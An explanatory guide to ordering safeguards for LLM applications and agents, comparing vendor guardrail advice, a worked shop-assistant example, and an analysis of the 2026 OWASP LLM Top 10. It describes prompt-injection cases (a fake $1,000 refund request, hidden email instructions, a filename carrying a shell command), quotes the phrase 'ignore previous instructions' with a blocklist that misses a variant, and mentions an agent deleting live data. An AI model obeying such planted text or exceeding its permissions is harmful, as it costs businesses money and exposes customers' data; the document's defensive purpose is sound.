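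Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's new system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer classifier was also a probe, but the fluent attack got past it every time. Their attacker could check each draft against the probe, which users of a hosted product can't do, and the probe had no stronger filter behind it.

Most developers can't build such a probe, because they have no access to the internal activity of a model they rent. They can still put a small guard model in front of a larger one. Their refusal rate will probably be higher than 0.05%, since many ordinary customers ask about medicines, fights or sex, while few ask about anything close to nuclear weapons.

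### A test for adding another layer

A filter's advertised detection rate doesn't tell a team how much that filter would add to the ones it already has. Another layer is worth adding if

new harmful requests caught × harm from each > new good requests stopped × cost of each + running costs

A harmful request is "new" if the existing filters would have let it through. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests a week, and its current filter lets 20 harmful ones through. A second filter would catch 12 of those. It would also block 150 good requests, but the current filter already blocks 50 of them, so the second filter would add 100 false blocks. The team would lose about eight good requests for every additional harmful one it catches. This is worthwhile if the harmful replies could help someone hurt themselves, but not if they contain only mild insults. How much a false block hurts the customer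 also depends on the refusal's wording and on whether the customer can reach a person.

The team can run the new filter without blocking anything, then read the requests that only it flagged and count the good ones. Harmful requests that the current filter misses are harder to count because they are rare. In this example, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen requests that had passed the current filter would find only about two. The team therefore also needs a set of test attacks made with more than one method, since the same guard model can let through 3% of attacks from one attacker and 19% from another.

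Before adding a second filter, the team should check whether lowering the current filter's threshold would catch the same 12 requests with fewer false blocks. If the second filter still looks better, the team needs to run the final test on the complete application with every layer switched on.

Teams can use the same comparison to decide whether to keep an existing filter. If for months it has caught nothing that the others missed, and it also catches none of the test attacks that the others miss, removing it causes no measurable loss of protection and may stop some customers' legitimate requests from being blocked.

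## OpenAI's guide to building agents: a build order worked through

A team that has no safeguards yet can't compare filters by what each one adds, so it needs another way to choose the first few. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, released in 2025 for teams building their first agent, gives one order. OpenAI advises teams to start with data privacy and content safety, then add guardrails for the failures and unusual cases they meet in real use, and keep adjusting the guardrails to balance security with user experience.

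This order works for common mistakes that do little harm. A team has to decide on protections against rare, severe or irreversible mistakes before it launches each new ability, because this order works badly for them.

### Seven guardrails, six of which check text

OpenAI uses "guardrail" broadly. The code example in its guide flags customers who seem about to cancel a subscription, which has nothing to do with security. The guide lists seven types of guardrail but doesn't specify how to build most of them, so the last column gives the usual way to build each one.

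| Guardrail | Purpose | Usually decided by |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance classifier | Flags off-topic messages, such as a question about the Empire State Building | A model |
| Safety classifier | Flags jailbreaks and prompt injections | A model |
| Filter for personal data | Checks replies for names, addresses and the like | Code or a model |
| Moderation | Flags hate speech, harassment and violence | A model |
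| Tool safeguards | Trigger extra checks for risky tools | Code |
| Rules-based protections | Block listed words, long inputs and known attack patterns | Code |
| Output validation | Checks that replies fit the company's values | Mostly a model |

OpenAI illustrates several of these with a message that tells an assistant to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. Two small models, a moderation service and a few rules check the message. If it passes, the agent can call the refund function. An attack this blunt would probably fail, but a customer could also write politely that a kettle arrived broken and that they are owed a $1,000 refund. That message is neither off topic nor abusive, and only the order record shows that the kettle cost $60.

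Tool safeguards could catch this. The developer rates each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change data, whether anyone can reverse the change, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating triggers an extra check or a pause until a person approves. At the shop, searching the help pages would be low risk and issuing refunds would be high risk.

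Looking up an order is harder to rate. It changes nothing and moves no money, yet it can reveal someone's home address. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework lists similar factors but also includes how sensitive the data is and how much a single call can affect. A team using OpenAI's ratings should add both.

### Checks that run alongside the model

OpenAI's software kit for agents runs guardrails at the same time as the main model by default, so the model starts work immediately. If a guardrail detects a violation, the kit raises an error. OpenAI calls this approach optimistic execution.

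Suppose a guardrail runs in parallel with the model and takes 0.8 seconds, while the full reply takes three. If the application shows the reply only once it is complete, it can discard a bad one before anyone reads it, and the check adds no delay. But if the model requests a refund after 0.5 seconds and the payment takes 0.2, the money is sent 0.1 seconds before the check finishes. Running checks in parallel suits text that the application can still withhold, but the application should wait for the result before it runs a tool that pays, sends or deletes.

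OpenAI also says a person should take over when the agent fails repeatedly, for example when it still can't work out what a customer wants after several attempts, or when an action is high-risk, such as cancelling an order, approving a large refund or making a payment. OpenAI wants human oversight of high-risk actions until the team is confident in the agent, but it doesn't say how much evidence that takes. Fifty correct refunds in a row would be weak evidence, since an agent that gets one refund in 50 wrong on average has a 36% chance of getting 50 in a row right.

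### What the three steps leave out

OpenAI tells teams to combine guardrails with strong authentication and authorisation, strict access controls and standard software security. This advice is one sentence in a long guide, but it covers everything that went wrong at McHire and Lilli. Filtering the model's replies would not have helped in either case.

The three steps therefore give an order for adding only guardrails to an application that already has the baseline safeguards. A reader who skips to the numbered list could easily miss this.

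### When learning from failures is too late

One advantage of adding guardrails after failures is that the team spends its time on problems that exist. Rules against imagined problems can hinder customers. One of the four checks that Reddy and colleagues wrote for an airline agent was right only 5% of the times it fired.

The drawback is that some user runs into each failure before there is a safeguard for it. In response, OpenAI recommends starting small, testing with real users, extending the agent gradually and involving people most in the early days. It also tells teams to cover the risks they already know about, so its advice isn't purely reactive.

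How much a small launch reveals depends on how often a failure happens. If it occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the shop runs a pilot of 200 conversations. An error that affects one conversation in 20 will almost certainly appear. An error that affects one in 1,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing, yet it would happen about ten times in a month of 10,000 conversations.

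Pilot users also differ from later ones. In its safety guidance for the Gemini API, Google compares a haiku generator with a tool that helps law firms draft contracts. The haiku generator is less risky in itself, but it may attract a wider public, with more people who try to abuse it. Similarly, a shop that invites 50 regular customers to a pilot learns little about fraudsters.

Some harms are unacceptable even once. The shop can apologise for giving the wrong opening hours and correct them the same day, but it can't undo showing a customer's address to a stranger. The customer may also never find out, so the shop may not get a complaint.

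Having people approve risky actions helps only if they read the requests. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each. The 93% alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. The shop is in a better position than many, because its own staff would review refunds and they know what its products cost.

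### What Anthropic, Google and Microsoft put first

Google and Microsoft start with whose permissions the agent uses. Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents*, part of its Agent Development Kit documentation, makes a risk assessment the first task and lists identity and authorisation before guardrails among the protections. A tool can act under the agent's own account, which is simple but gives every user's request the same access, or under the user's account, which limits the agent to what that user could do. Google warns that users often delegate broader permissions than the agent needs, so the tools also need their own limits. Díaz and colleagues, also at Google, describe rules in code as the first layer of defence and model-based defences as the second.

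Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* distinguishes four layers: the model, the platform's filters and logs, the application, and how the product is presented to users. Microsoft considers the application decisive because it is the only layer that developers fully control. An agent should start with no permissions and should have its own identity, which Microsoft says "is not a feature you add later". Microsoft sells identity management, so establishing identity early suits its business, but the reasoning is sound. If five agents share one account, nobody can restrict or shut down one without affecting the others.

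Anthropic's engineers reach a similar order for their own products. They first limit what the agent can reach, then steer the model's behaviour. But Anthropic's page for outside developers, *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, first recommends screening users' messages with a small model, then filtering for known attacks and writing a firmer system prompt. For instructions hidden in emails or documents, it lists eight measures, and limiting the model's access is the sixth. The page covers only manipulation of the model, and a list isn't necessarily a build order, but a developer who worked through it from the top would add several model-based controls before the first hard limit.

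Anthropic also expects teams to match the protection to the threat. Its *Securely deploying AI agents* compares several kinds of isolation and says that "not every deployment needs maximum security." One of the stronger options, gVisor, intercepts a program's requests to the operating system and can make programs that constantly open and close files 10 to 200 times slower.

The companies disagree most clearly about refunds. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a later page than the guide, gives the example of an agent that offers a refund it shouldn't. OpenAI calls clearer instructions and examples the best way to reduce that risk. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, consider instructions insufficient. They built a support agent for a shop and describe a customer who demands $10,000 for a damaged $149 order. They argue that an attacker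 can bypass a line in the system prompt that forbids refunds above the order total, and that a new model may follow it less reliably, so they put the limit in code outside the model.

A limit in code guards against both the misunderstandings OpenAI had in mind and the attacker Saboo and Dong considered. A shop that issues refunds should therefore have one, even if its instructions are excellent.

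Saboo and Dong's sample code also shows how such a rule can fail. It blocks messages that contain certain phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". The attack in their article begins with "Ignore all previous instructions", and the printed list misses it because of the extra word "all". Another check blocks changes to orders unless the text "149.00" appears somewhere in the database command. A command that set the refund to 10000.00 for every order with a total of 149.00 would therefore pass. The code is only a demonstration, and comparing the two amounts as numbers would fix the second problem.

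Microsoft's advice for its Agent Framework avoids both mistakes. Microsoft tells developers to treat every value the model supplies as untrusted and to compare it with known good values instead of searching for bad patterns. It recommends parameterised queries to prevent SQL injection, whereas OpenAI's guide mentions blocklists and pattern filters.

The advice on approvals differs too. On its later page, OpenAI wants users to confirm every operation by tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, even those that only read data. Microsoft's framework runs all tools without approval by default, and developers must turn it on for risky ones. Microsoft adds that code should decide when a person reviews an action, because an attacker who can fool the model could also persuade it not to ask. Given how often Anthropic's users approved requests, confirming every read would probably make people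 less careful with the requests that matter.

All four companies want developers to restrict what agents can access, and none relies on the model alone for irreversible actions. None offers data comparing build orders, so their agreement rests on expert judgement.

### A support assistant in four stages

Suppose the shop follows OpenAI's advice to start small and adds one ability at a time to its assistant. Before launching each ability, the team works out what new harm it makes possible.

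| Stage | New harm | Needed before launch | Can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public answers | Invented policies | Replies that quote the shop's published pages | Jailbreak detector |
| A customer's own orders | One customer reads another's order | Login, and an access check on every order | Filter for personal data in replies |
| Refunds | Payments the shop doesn't owe | Limits in the refund code, and staff approval | Injection classifier |
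| Outside email | Strangers' text steers the assistant | A model without tools to read the email, and staff to send replies | Tracking the origin of all data |

**Public answers.** At first the assistant only answers questions, using the help pages. Besides the quotations, it needs a label, a way to reach staff and a ready-made filter for harmful content. It also needs limits on the length and number of messages, which Microsoft's framework, for example, leaves to the developer. Without these limits, a script that sent 100,000 messages overnight at one cent each would cost the shop $1,000.

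OpenAI's second step works well here. Staff can read the first few hundred conversations, find the questions the assistant answers badly and improve the help pages. A relevance classifier can wait until they see how many people use the chat for unrelated tasks, such as homework.

**A customer's own orders.** The access check has to work from the first day, because a pilot is unlikely to reveal that it is missing. In Google's sample code, the application compares the user number in the model's tool request with the one in the login session. The shop can go further and never ask the model for that number:

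```
def get_order(order_number, session):
    order = orders.find(order_number)
    if order is None or order.customer != session.customer:
        return "No such order on this account"
    return order.status, order.items
```

The model supplies the order number, and the application supplies the session. The function returns the same message whether the order doesn't exist or belongs to someone else, so nobody can use it to discover which order numbers are real. It also leaves out the delivery address, because the assistant can tell a customer where a parcel is without it. A filter for personal data would therefore add little.

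**Refunds.** A team can easily add refunds by giving a read-only account more access. Microsoft (2026) describes how an agent starts with read access, the team then wants it to fix the problems it finds, and someone grants it more access than it needs. The shop should instead leave the order lookup's account unchanged and create a separate one for the refund tool.

The refund code checks that the order belongs to the customer and is no more than 30 days old. It also adds the requested amount to any earlier refunds on the order and refuses the request if the total is more than the customer paid. If it didn't count earlier refunds, a customer could get three $60 refunds for one $60 kettle.

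A customer who lies about a broken kettle can still get $60, because the code can't check whether the kettle is broken. A daily refund limit of $1,000 would cap losses from such claims at $2,000 over a weekend. At first, staff should approve every refund, which would take half an hour a day if there are 30 refunds and each takes a minute. Once staff have compared several hundred of the assistant's proposals with their own decisions, they might let it issue refunds below $30 by itself.

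An injection classifier can wait because the limits apply whatever the customer writes. One of Saboo and Dong's protections can also wait. It has each agent sign its changes to the database so that an audit can detect tampering, but an agent fooled by an attacker would still sign the wrong refund.

**Outside email** undermines the earlier stages because the access check compared each order with the customer's login, and an email comes without one. Senders can also forge their addresses. The assistant should therefore send order details only to the address on the customer's account. If someone asks for a refund by email, it can reply with a link to the chat, where the customer has to log in.

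The email may also contain hidden instructions. A model without tools can read it and return only an order number and a type of request from a fixed list, such as "late", "broken" or "other". OpenAI recommends structured outputs like this because they make it harder for attackers to pass on instructions, though it concedes that some risk remains. A free-text summary field would undo much of that protection. Even with the fixed list, a malicious email can cause the model to choose the wrong type, which leads to the wrong draft, but a member of staff can correct the draft before sending it.

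Anthropic suggests two measures that take perhaps an hour. The first is to pass the email to the model as a tool's result, which Anthropic trains its models to treat with suspicion. The second is to wrap the email in JSON, a data format that marks exactly where a piece of text begins and ends, so that an attacker can't fake the end of the email and continue as if they were the developer.

Full data tracking, as in Microsoft's FIDES, can wait only while staff send every reply, and it is hard to add later.

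### Estimating what to build next

Once each launch has the safeguards it needs, the team still has to decide what to build with its remaining time. Google compares this to triaging bugs in software, and tells developers to consider how likely and how serious each harm is. A team can add how much a safeguard would help and how long it would take to build:

priority = incidents per year × loss per incident × share prevented ÷ days of work

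The result is the yearly loss that each day of work prevents. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Safeguard | Incidents per year | Loss per incident | Share prevented | Days of work | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access check on orders | 2 | $50,000 | 0.9 | 3 | $30,000 a day |
| Injection classifier | 4 | $5,000 | 0.5 | 10 | $1,000 a day |

The access check comes first by a factor of 30, although the classifier deals with twice as many incidents.

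The access check takes three days only if the chat already has a login. Suppose it doesn't, and adding one takes 12 days. If the team scored the login separately, it would get zero and come last, because it prevents nothing until another safeguard uses it. The team has to score the two together, which gives $90,000 ÷ 15 days, or $6,000 a day.

The login also reduces the work needed for other safeguards. A limit on refunds per customer might prevent 80% of six incidents a year that cost $1,500 each, which would save $7,200 a year. The limit takes one day to write, but the shop can't apply it without knowing who the customer is. If the 12 days for the login are included, the limit scores about $550 a day, behind the classifier. Once the login exists, the limit scores $7,200 a day and moves ahead of the classifier.

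A guessed input can also change the order. If the team expects an access failure once in 20 years instead of twice a year, the access check drops to $750 a day and the classifier comes first. A small shop has no data to determine which guess is right. It may find incidents to consider in expert rankings such as the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of security risks, but these don't give frequencies. The team can instead enter a low and a high guess for each input. If one safeguard's low result is above another's high result, their order stays the same anywhere within the guessed ranges. If the results overlap, the team should choose on other grounds, such as which safeguard would be harder to add later.

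The share of incidents prevented is especially uncertain when attackers can try again. If every attacker makes five independent attempts, a classifier that stops half of all attempts lets at least one through 97% of the time. It then prevents about 3% of incidents, and its priority falls from $1,000 to about $60 a day.

The formula also leaves out what a safeguard costs after it is built. If the classifier wrongly blocks 100 customers a week and each block costs the shop $2 in staff time and lost sales, the false blocks cost $10,400 a year, more than the $10,000 the classifier saves. The team also has to recalculate the scores after adding each safeguard. If limits on refunds reduce the loss per successful injection from $5,000 to $1,000, the classifier scores only $200 a day, even before subtracting the cost of false blocks.

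Average losses are misleading when a single loss could put a company out of business. Suppose the shop faces a 1% chance each year of a leak that would cost $5 million, and 20 days of work would remove 90% of that risk. The estimated benefit is $2,250 per day of work, which ranks well below the limit on refunds per customer, even though the leak would put the shop out of business and refund fraud would only cause a bad month. The team should make protection against such a leak a condition of launch and use the estimate only to order the remaining work.

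## The OWASP Top 10 of 2026: expert priorities against recorded incidents

To decide which safeguard to build next, a team needs to know how often each kind of incident happens, but few teams have had enough incidents to estimate this. Many consult the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance. On 3 August, OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications. For the first time, it compared the experts' ranking with recorded incidents, and the two differed widely on prompt injection and misinformation.

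### How OWASP made the list

Hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks matter most. The OWASP project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the security company ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to sort these records. Of the records, 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and the other 14% were left out.

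The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the recorded incidents for one-quarter. OWASP's project leaders wanted to keep a single noisy year of incident data from outweighing the vote, while still letting a wide gap between the two move a risk up or down.

OWASP probably combined scores rather than ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, so its weighted average rank would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A risk that came second in both would average 2 and finish ahead of it. With scores, a large lead in the vote can outweigh a poor result in the incident data.

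Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the new order and the changes since 2025:

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text makes the model depart from its instructions |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private or confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model does damage with tools, permissions or independence it didn't need |
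| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software component from elsewhere is unsafe |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone manipulates the data a model learns from or retrieves |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests use up money or computing power without limit |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The model states something false, and people or programs act on it |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Outsiders extract system prompts, tool descriptions or other hidden text |
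| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in a document search index leak or distort information |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | The application uses the model's output without checking it |

Unbounded consumption climbed the most, by four places, and improper output handling fell the most, by five. Hidden context exposure, called system prompt leakage in 2025, now covers more kinds of hidden text.

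### Why are there so few recorded prompt injections?

OWASP attributes the low number of recorded prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". It says teams work so hard to prevent injection that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

This explanation is plausible, but it would fit any risk with few incidents. It also seems at odds with OWASP's main advice to assume that attackers will fool the model. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that injection techniques are advancing faster than models learn to detect them. His statement and the explanation can both be true if teams limit what a fooled model can do, because an injection that achieves nothing rarely becomes a recorded incident. One way to test the explanation would be to compare well-defended products with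 poorly defended ones. If the explanation is right, the poorly defended products should have far more injection incidents.

Under-reporting could also produce a low count. Victims of an attack like EchoLeak may never notice it, and a company that fixes an injection flaw in its internal assistant has little reason to publish it. However, IBM's survey asked breached organisations directly and also found injection less common than compromised interfaces or badly configured cloud services. Unpublished incidents therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the survey would still miss attacks that the organisations didn't notice.

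The choice of databases also matters. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub security advisories that mention language models. An advisory is a public notice of a flaw in a software package. Two researchers read a random sample of 100 advisories about packages used in LLM applications and labelled them with OWASP's 2025 categories. An advisory could have several labels.

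| Risk | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| Misinformation | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |

Prompt injection ranked third in this sample of 100 advisories, with 18%. In OWASP's data, its share was at most one incident in eleven, or 9%, if each incident had one label and ten other risks were at least as common. The sample is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the true share among such advisories is probably between 12% and 27%.

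The GitHub sample contains no misinformation cases because nobody issues a software advisory when a chatbot gives a wrong answer. Most of OWASP's misinformation cases therefore probably came from the AI harm database. If so, the ranking depends on how many records came from each source. Suppose that 18% of the records in vulnerability databases involve injection and none involve misinformation, as in the GitHub sample, and that the shares in the harm database are 2% and 40% (invented figures).

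| Share of records from vulnerability databases | Prompt injection | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14.8% | 8% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 32% |

The order reverses even though attackers, defenders and models are the same in both rows.

Different rules about what counts as an incident can have a similar effect. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a separate open collection, includes attacks that researchers have only demonstrated, and it has an entry for each type of attack in two popular testing tools. A collection like this could contain many injections even if no customer had ever suffered one.

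Automatic classification adds more uncertainty. GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a model was involved, so a classifier has to infer it from the description. GitHub lists a flaw in the package spacy-llm, for example, as code injection, although the attack works through a prompt template. An injection can also be one step in a longer attack. Of the 18 injection advisories, 13 also involved improper output handling, excessive agency or both. A classifier that labeled those 13 only by the later step would count at most five of the 18 as prompt injection.

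The low count is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous injection is. A team can't conclude from it that its own product's defences are working, although Invicti, which sells security testing, interprets low counts that way. The count is also a poor reason to neglect injection, which led to comparatively costly incidents in IBM's survey.

### Misinformation needs no attacker

Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom of their list, but it was near the top in the incident data. According to Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the likely reason is that security specialists think mostly about attackers. Cursor's support bot and Air Canada's chatbot both caused trouble with no attacker involved.

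However, the incident data may exaggerate the difference, because anyone can post a chatbot's wrong answer online, while data theft can go undetected. Counting incidents also gives a harmless mistake the same weight as a damaging one.

OWASP argues for taking misinformation more seriously because a model's output increasingly triggers actions. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that reports a nonexistent critical flaw, which an engineer then spends three hours investigating. An agent with write access to live systems could do more damage by acting on its own false report.

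OWASP recommends basing answers on authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them. This should rank well above seventh for a public chatbot without tools, because the chatbot can still give users false information, such as a made-up refund policy, even though it has no agency to restrict and may hold no private data.

### Excessive agency, where the vote and the record agree

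Excessive agency rose from sixth to third. In its announcement a month after the list, OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of Zenity, an AI security company, who says that expert judgement and the record "agree most clearly" on this risk. Excessive agency also came second among the advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled, which supports his view. According to Infosecurity Magazine, expert judgement and the record also agree closely on sensitive information disclosure. The two are not fully independent, though, because practitioners read about many of the same incidents before they vote.

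OWASP distinguishes three causes: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Replit's agent, for instance, had permission to delete live data when it only needed to change a test copy. The main remedies are to give an agent fewer tools, each with fewer functions and narrower permissions.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the high ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, and that more gates and approvals won't make it safe. He would instead invest in detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. The two approaches suit different actions. Fast detection helps when a team can undo the damage, as with a soft-deleted database, but it helps much less once an agent has sent confidential files to a stranger.

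### A ranking of risks is not an order of work

No known defence stops every prompt injection, so a team that tried to eliminate it before starting on the second risk would never reach the second. Improper output handling is last on the list, but a team can often fix it in a day.

The two risks are also connected. Shifat and colleagues describe an attack in which malicious text influences the model's input to a tool, and the application passes that input unchecked to a program that runs commands. For example, the model might give a file-conversion tool the file name "invoice.pdf; delete everything". If the application pastes this name into a command line, the computer may run the part after the semicolon as a command. The application can avoid this by passing the name to the converter as a separate value, in which case the converter only reports that no such file exists.

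Ten of the 18 injection advisories also involved improper output handling. Fixing output handling, ranked tenth, might therefore have stopped more than half of these cases of injection, ranked first. Practitioners may have moved output handling down the list only because other risks became more urgent. OWASP widened the category in 2026 to include programs that automatically fetch images or links from a model's reply, which is how EchoLeak worked.

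Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of programming error specific to language models. The most common errors they found were code injection, command injection and unsafe loading of external data. An ordinary code review can find many of these before launch, even when the resulting risk has a new name.

The table gives a possible first step for five of the risks. The effort is a rough estimate for a small application.

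| Risk and rank | First step | Likely effort | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (1) | Remove tools the task doesn't need | Hours | Misuse of the remaining tools |
| Sensitive information disclosure (2) | Check permissions before each search | Days, or longer for an archive already indexed | Leaks of data the user is allowed to see |
| Unbounded consumption (6) | Limit spending per user and steps per request | Hours | Attackers with many accounts |
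| Hidden context exposure (8) | Take passwords and keys out of prompts | Hours | Exposure of the instructions themselves |
| Improper output handling (10) | Show replies as plain text and pass tool inputs as separate values | About a day | False or harmful text |

A limit on the number of requests is not enough to control spending. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, an AI security company, told ReversingLabs that one request can lead to hundreds of operations. If every request triggers 200 model calls at one cent each, a user limited to 100 requests a day can still cost the company $200 a day. OWASP therefore recommends spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents.

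OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover hidden context. An SC Media article produced with OWASP adds that hidden text should not be the only means of enforcing permissions. Lilli's case illustrates another reason not to rely on it alone, since an intruder who can edit a prompt can remove its rules.

OWASP arranges its mitigations for sensitive information disclosure in tiers, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as a graduated path to implementation. Tiers are useful because the measures differ in effort and reliability. The advice in OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* ranges from cleaning user data before it enters a training set to telling the model in its system prompt what not to reveal. Such an instruction is quick to write, but OWASP warns that an injection could bypass it.

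A team with an assistant for company documents could adapt such a path by first adding permission checks before each search, then removing personal data the assistant doesn't need, and finally adding a filter on replies. The first two steps would leave less for the filter to catch.

### OWASP's maturity framework for agents

A team has to know which AI tools it has before it can restrict them. Mend.io, which sells software that lists such tools, recommends making a list first and asking whether each tool can call other systems, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can change. A small company can do this with a spreadsheet.

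In June 2026, OWASP published a framework that compares such tools with an organisation's ability to supervise them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes the framework's six levels of adoption.

| Level | What people use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AT0 | AI tools that nobody approved | An employee pastes customer emails into a private chatbot account |
| AT1 | An assistant fully controlled by its vendor | A writing aid in an office program |
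| AT2 | An AI platform connected to the organisation's data that can't run arbitrary code | A search assistant for company documents |
| AT3 | An agent that an employee sets up without programming | A workflow that updates sales records |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code | A coding assistant |
| AT5 | An agent that the organisation built itself | The online shop's support assistant |

The second scale rates governance from 0 to 3. At level 0, the organisation has no policy for agents and keeps few logs. At level 1, it runs pilot projects without defined limits on what an agent may decide. Level 2 requires written policies, a named owner, logs and human involvement in high-impact decisions. At level 3, the organisation monitors agents continuously, can pause them immediately and enforces its policies in code.

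Each combination of the two scales is rated green, yellow or red. Green means governance matches the deployment, yellow means supervisors may not see everything the agents do, and red means governance is inadequate. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who co-led the report, told an audience of security professionals not to operate in the red cells.

A team in a red cell can build better controls or reduce the agent's permissions until the existing controls are enough. Reducing permissions is often much faster. For example, if the online shop has no staff to approve refunds, it can remove the refund tool today and restore it once someone is available. A ranked list of risks doesn't draw attention to this option because it leads teams to ask only what to build.

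The adoption levels are an imperfect guide to danger because they mainly describe how an agent was made. An in-house agent that only quotes help pages is at AT5, while a no-code workflow that pays invoices is at AT3 but could do far more harm. Fogel's team also wants controls such as live monitoring and very short-lived credentials, which may be excessive for a small shop with one agent.

### First controls for each kind of application

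Hashemi Natanzi and Tang start with what the application does. They rate seven scenarios by priority and name the first controls for each. A public chatbot without tools is a medium priority, and a coding assistant with terminal access is a high one. The other five are:

| Application | Priority | First controls |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant for private company documents | High | Permission checks before search, labels for where text came from, isolation of untrusted text, logs |
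| Email, calendar or browser agent | High | Narrow tools, human confirmation, special handling of untrusted text, transaction logs |
| Model fine-tuned for a specialist field | Medium to high | Data audit, privacy tests, repeated safety tests, version control |
| Openly distributed model | High | Signed files, safe file formats, reproducible releases, checks on software components |
| Assistant for security work | High | Access by role, audit logs, policy checks, controlled environments for tools |

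The priority ratings are of limited use because five of the seven scenarios are rated high. The lists of controls are more helpful. The list for company documents includes both baseline safeguards (permission checks and logs) and advanced ones (labels and isolation). A team that postponed all the advanced safeguards would leave out half of this list, including the labels, which are hard to add to an archive later.

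Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also describe risk as a function of five factors:

R = f(E, F, I, D, O)

E is exposure (how many people, documents and tools can reach the system), F is how feasible an attack is, I is the attack's impact, D is the maturity of the defences, and O is how well the team could reconstruct an incident afterwards. The paper doesn't specify the function f, so a team can't calculate a score from these factors, as it can with the estimate of losses prevented per day of work. But the factors are a useful checklist, and O is easy to overlook. If an agent sends a wrong refund and nobody recorded which document it had read or who approved the payment, the team can't tell whether to fix the prompt, the permissions or the approval process.

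The scenarios are based on the researchers' judgement, not incident counts, and real products often fit more than one. The shop's assistant starts as a public chatbot, but once it reads outside email it is also an email agent and needs the first controls for both scenarios.
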